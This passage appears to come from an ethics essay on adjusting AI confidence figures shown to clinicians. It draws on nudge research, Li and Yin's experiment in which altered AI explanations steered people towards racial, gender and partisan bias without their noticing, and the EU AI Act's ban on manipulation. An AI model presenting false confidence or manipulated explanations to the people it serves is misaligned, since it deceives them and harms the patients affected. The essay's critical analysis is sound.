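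The designer of the adjusted display, however, alters information, while the judge only withholds it. Suppose a defendant has three old convictions for burglary, and a judge knows from research that jurors who heard of only one would give it the weight that three deserve. The judge may keep all three from the jury. But showing 90% is like announcing that there was only one, which the judge may not do even though it might lead the jurors to weigh the record correctly.

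Jurors who don't hear about the burglaries have an incomplete picture, but what the judge tells them is true. A clinician who sees 90% may use the false figure in other decisions, such as whether to order a further test. The courts' rules are also public. Lawyers for both sides know what the jury isn't hearing, argue about it before the judge, and can appeal. In the hospital, perhaps nobody who represents the clinician or the patient ever sees the 80%.

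Withholding the confidence figure isn't always better than adjusting it. Selective evidence can mislead people as badly as false evidence, and a clinician who reads confidence figures too low would have even less reason to follow the AI if the figure were hidden. If what matters is the accuracy of people's beliefs, an adjusted figure is better for that clinician than no figure.

The altered figure gives the overconfident clinician more accurate beliefs about patients but a less accurate belief about the AI, and someone has to decide which matters more. The Stanford procedure settled this implicitly by minimising errors in people's final answers and ignoring what they believed about the AI. The hospital's closest equivalent to the jury rule would be a published policy of hiding the AI's confidence figure on the kinds of scan where it misleads clinicians, while keeping it on file for anyone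 who later reviews the case.

### Whether people accept being steered

Sunstein cites surveys in which strong majorities in the United States, Australia and several European countries approve of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden replies that people may think nudges are good for others and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. People may also approve of a nudge because they approve of its goal.

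The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the surveys in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (2018) to separate the two. They questioned students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States about imaginary policies. One would enrol employees in a savings plan at 8% of pay unless they opted out. Another would require workplace cafeterias to play background music that unconsciously leads people to avoid unhealthy food, and an alternative to the music would put green labels on healthy dishes. The students also chose between the music and the labels at various levels of effectiveness, which showed whether they would accept a less effective policy to avoid a method they disliked.

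| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about the government's savings default | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| Negative about the government's background music | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| Negative about the same music from an employer | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| Negative about the government's green labels | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Prefer the labels even if the music works better | 61% | 67% | 55% |

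Almost nobody objected to the goal of healthier eating, so the opposition to the music was about the method. Worries about manipulation and about where such policies might lead best explained this opposition. About half of the students who didn't oppose the music shared these worries.

Some students also rejected a savings plan they would otherwise have joined. Between 74% and 79% said they would join if the plan were simply on offer, but fewer said they would stay in it if the government enrolled them automatically: 68% to 70% in Israel, 60% to 65% in the United States, and 42% to 55% in Germany. Real employees seem to resist less than these answers suggest. In the plan Madrian and Shea studied, 86% of recent recruits took part after enrollment became automatic.

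The choice between music and labels resembles the choice between an adjusted figure and a clearer display of the true one. Most of the students would have picked the labels even if they worked somewhat less well, and the music, unlike an adjusted figure, didn't involve telling anyone anything false. But the students were choosing about lunch, and clinicians whose patients would be misdiagnosed might put results first. The lower opposition to employers also suggests that clinicians might tolerate more from their own hospital than from a government. A hospital could measure this in the same way, by asking clinicians how many extra correct diagnoses in 100 would make them prefer the adjusted figures to the real ones.

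### One model of behaviour, two purposes

Vodrahalli and colleagues used a model of how people respond to advice in order to help them. Li and Yin (2024) show in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* how easily someone with worse motives can use the same kind of model. In their experiment, they kept the AI's recommendations the same but changed the accompanying explanations, which scored how much each feature of a case, such as a person's occupation, counted for or against the recommendation.

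The experiment had four tasks. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% on reoffending to 86% on toxicity. Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a model for each task to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The models predicted those decisions correctly between 65% and 79% of the time. Another 1,189 people then took part in the tests, and each saw either one of two standard kinds of explanation or one that Li and Yin had altered using the model.

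In the harmful version, the altered explanations pushed people to judge that men had high incomes and women didn't, or that black defendants would reoffend and white ones wouldn't. In the text tasks, they pushed people to see bias in Democratic-leaning texts but not in Republican-leaning ones, and toxicity when the targets were white but not when they were black. Participants' mistakes differed significantly more between groups on income, reoffending and bias, and the effect on toxicity was weaker. People who saw standard explanations had the same recommendations, so the difference came from the explanations.

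In the helpful version, Li and Yin altered the AI's explanations to steer people towards the answer produced by a method that combines human and AI judgements, which is usually more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations made people significantly more accurate on the income, reoffending and bias tasks. They made no significant difference on the toxicity task, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

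People who saw altered explanations, whether harmful or helpful, rated them about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as others rated the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. They infer this indirectly from the similar ratings, not from asking people whether the explanations seemed altered. Still, the ratings show that a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

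A confidence display has only one number to manipulate, whereas an explanation has many. The Stanford formula also used one curve for everyone and every case. But a designer could use different curves for different cases. If β were 0.8 for predictions that black defendants will reoffend and zero for the same predictions about white defendants, a real 80% would appear as 90% for black defendants and 80% for white defendants, and officials would probably follow the AI more often against black defendants. A single published curve would prevent this. Personalised curves could leave the figures unadjusted for clinicians who already read them correctly, but they would make abuse harder to find because an inspector would have to check hundreds of curves instead of one.

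### Control over the designer

Schmidt addresses the fear that the power to nudge lets some people impose their will on others. He calls this "alien control", where one party has power to influence another's life and the other has no control over that power. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit, who holds that such power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. Interference is not always objectionable on this view, because the person affected may control it. For example, someone who wants to eat less sugar might give their partner the key to the candy cabinet, on condition that they can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner keeps the cabinet locked, but the person who gave up the key is still in control.

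Schmidt argues that citizens can control a government's nudges in a similar way if the nudges are transparent and under democratic control. For transparency, he adopts Bovens's watchful-person requirement, as long as the effort needed is reasonable. He points out that drug approvals and car safety rules are harder to understand than most nudges. Democratic control requires elections, courts, regulators, and public interest groups that examine policies and contest them after they take effect. If openness makes a nudge less effective, he thinks the loss may be worth accepting.

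His defence excludes policies that rely on lying or deceit, so it doesn't cover an undisclosed 90%. He also notes that framing and anchoring are harder to spot than other nudges, and advises more care with them where incentives are poor and oversight is weak, "such as arguably the American health care system".

Schmidt worries more about companies' nudges than governments', because companies rarely explain their methods and answer mainly to shareholders. Customers can go elsewhere, but he doubts this is enough. A company that loses customers doesn't learn which nudge drove them away, customers often can't see the nudges, and a nudge that works increases sales. All of this applies to the supplier of a medical AI. A display that gets clinicians to follow the AI more often may also make it look more useful and so help sell it. The clinician is in a weaker position than an ordinary customer because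 the hospital chose the product, and the patient's position is weaker still.

A private designer would need a check like the one voters and courts place on a government. Schmidt thinks bodies such as workers' councils, hospital ethics boards and patient organisations could control nudges locally. A hospital board that included clinicians and patients could approve the formula, but control has to continue after consent, so the board would also need the original figures, results broken down by clinician and patient group, and the power to turn the adjustment off. Each clinician could also have a switch, which would be like getting back the key to the candy cabinet. Schmidt adds that the threat of regulation is sometimes enough to make companies behave.

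Thaler and Sunstein take the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls and offer it as a test that designers can apply to themselves. The principle rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. Thaler and Sunstein recommend it to private organisations too, and they link it to the ban on lying, because a government that can't defend its policies in public treats people as tools.

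A designer might pass this test with some audiences and fail it with others. The designer can easily tell a conference that people make better decisions with adjusted figures, and Vodrahalli and colleagues published their method in full. Telling clinicians, "We show you 90% when the answer is 80%, because you would otherwise ignore it," is harder. The designer could more comfortably defend the change to clinicians who read figures too low, since the aim is to give them an accurate idea of the AI. An honest designer would have to tell overconfident clinicians that they overrate themselves, and a hospital willing to say so has less need of the false figure.

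Passing the test may not be enough, because a hospital could defend its policy openly and still give clinicians no way to see the AI's unadjusted confidence figures.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Organisations that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

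Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if two conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions.

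The Commission classes a technique as deceptive if it presents false information to deceive people and influence their behaviour, and undermines their autonomy. An undisclosed change from 80% to 90% seems to fit. The designer need not intend any harm. The Commission makes some allowance for generative AI that produces falsehoods by accident, if its supplier has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health, but an adjusted figure is deliberate.

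The adjustment also exists to produce decisions that clinicians would not otherwise make. Whether the adjustment appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision is more debatable. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. A clinician who doesn't know about the adjustment lacks that knowledge. A designer could reply that a clinician who reads figures as lower than they are is better informed by the altered figure than by the real one.

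The ban probably doesn't cover most well-meant adjustments, because it requires significant harm. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly and judge harm case by case. It gives the example of a chatbot that steers users towards a healthy lifestyle. Such steering is not itself an offence, but the chatbot is prohibited if it exploits people's vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous habits, such as exercising to excess without rest or water, even if its provider never intended this. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.

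An adjusted medical display could still cause significant harm. A misdiagnosis can be serious, and harm to patients counts even though the display deceives the clinician, not the patients. In the original example, 20 patients gain a correct diagnosis and 15 lose one. The article's wording does not provide for weighing the 20 against the 15, but a designer could argue that the display makes harm less likely for patients as a whole. The designer could not argue this if the AI were less accurate than the clinicians.

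Experiments like the one at Stanford are lawful under the Act, which exempts scientific research and testing before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption would not cover trying out the display on real patients in a hospital. A display that the Act does not ban may still break other laws, including those on consumer protection and medical devices.

Some of the harm may be too gradual for the ban to catch. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) makes this argument about therapy chatbots, which can worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Adjusted confidence could similarly cause a few extra errors at a time among the best clinicians' patients. Average accuracy could still be rising, so a hospital would find those errors only by comparing each clinician's results with and without the adjustment.
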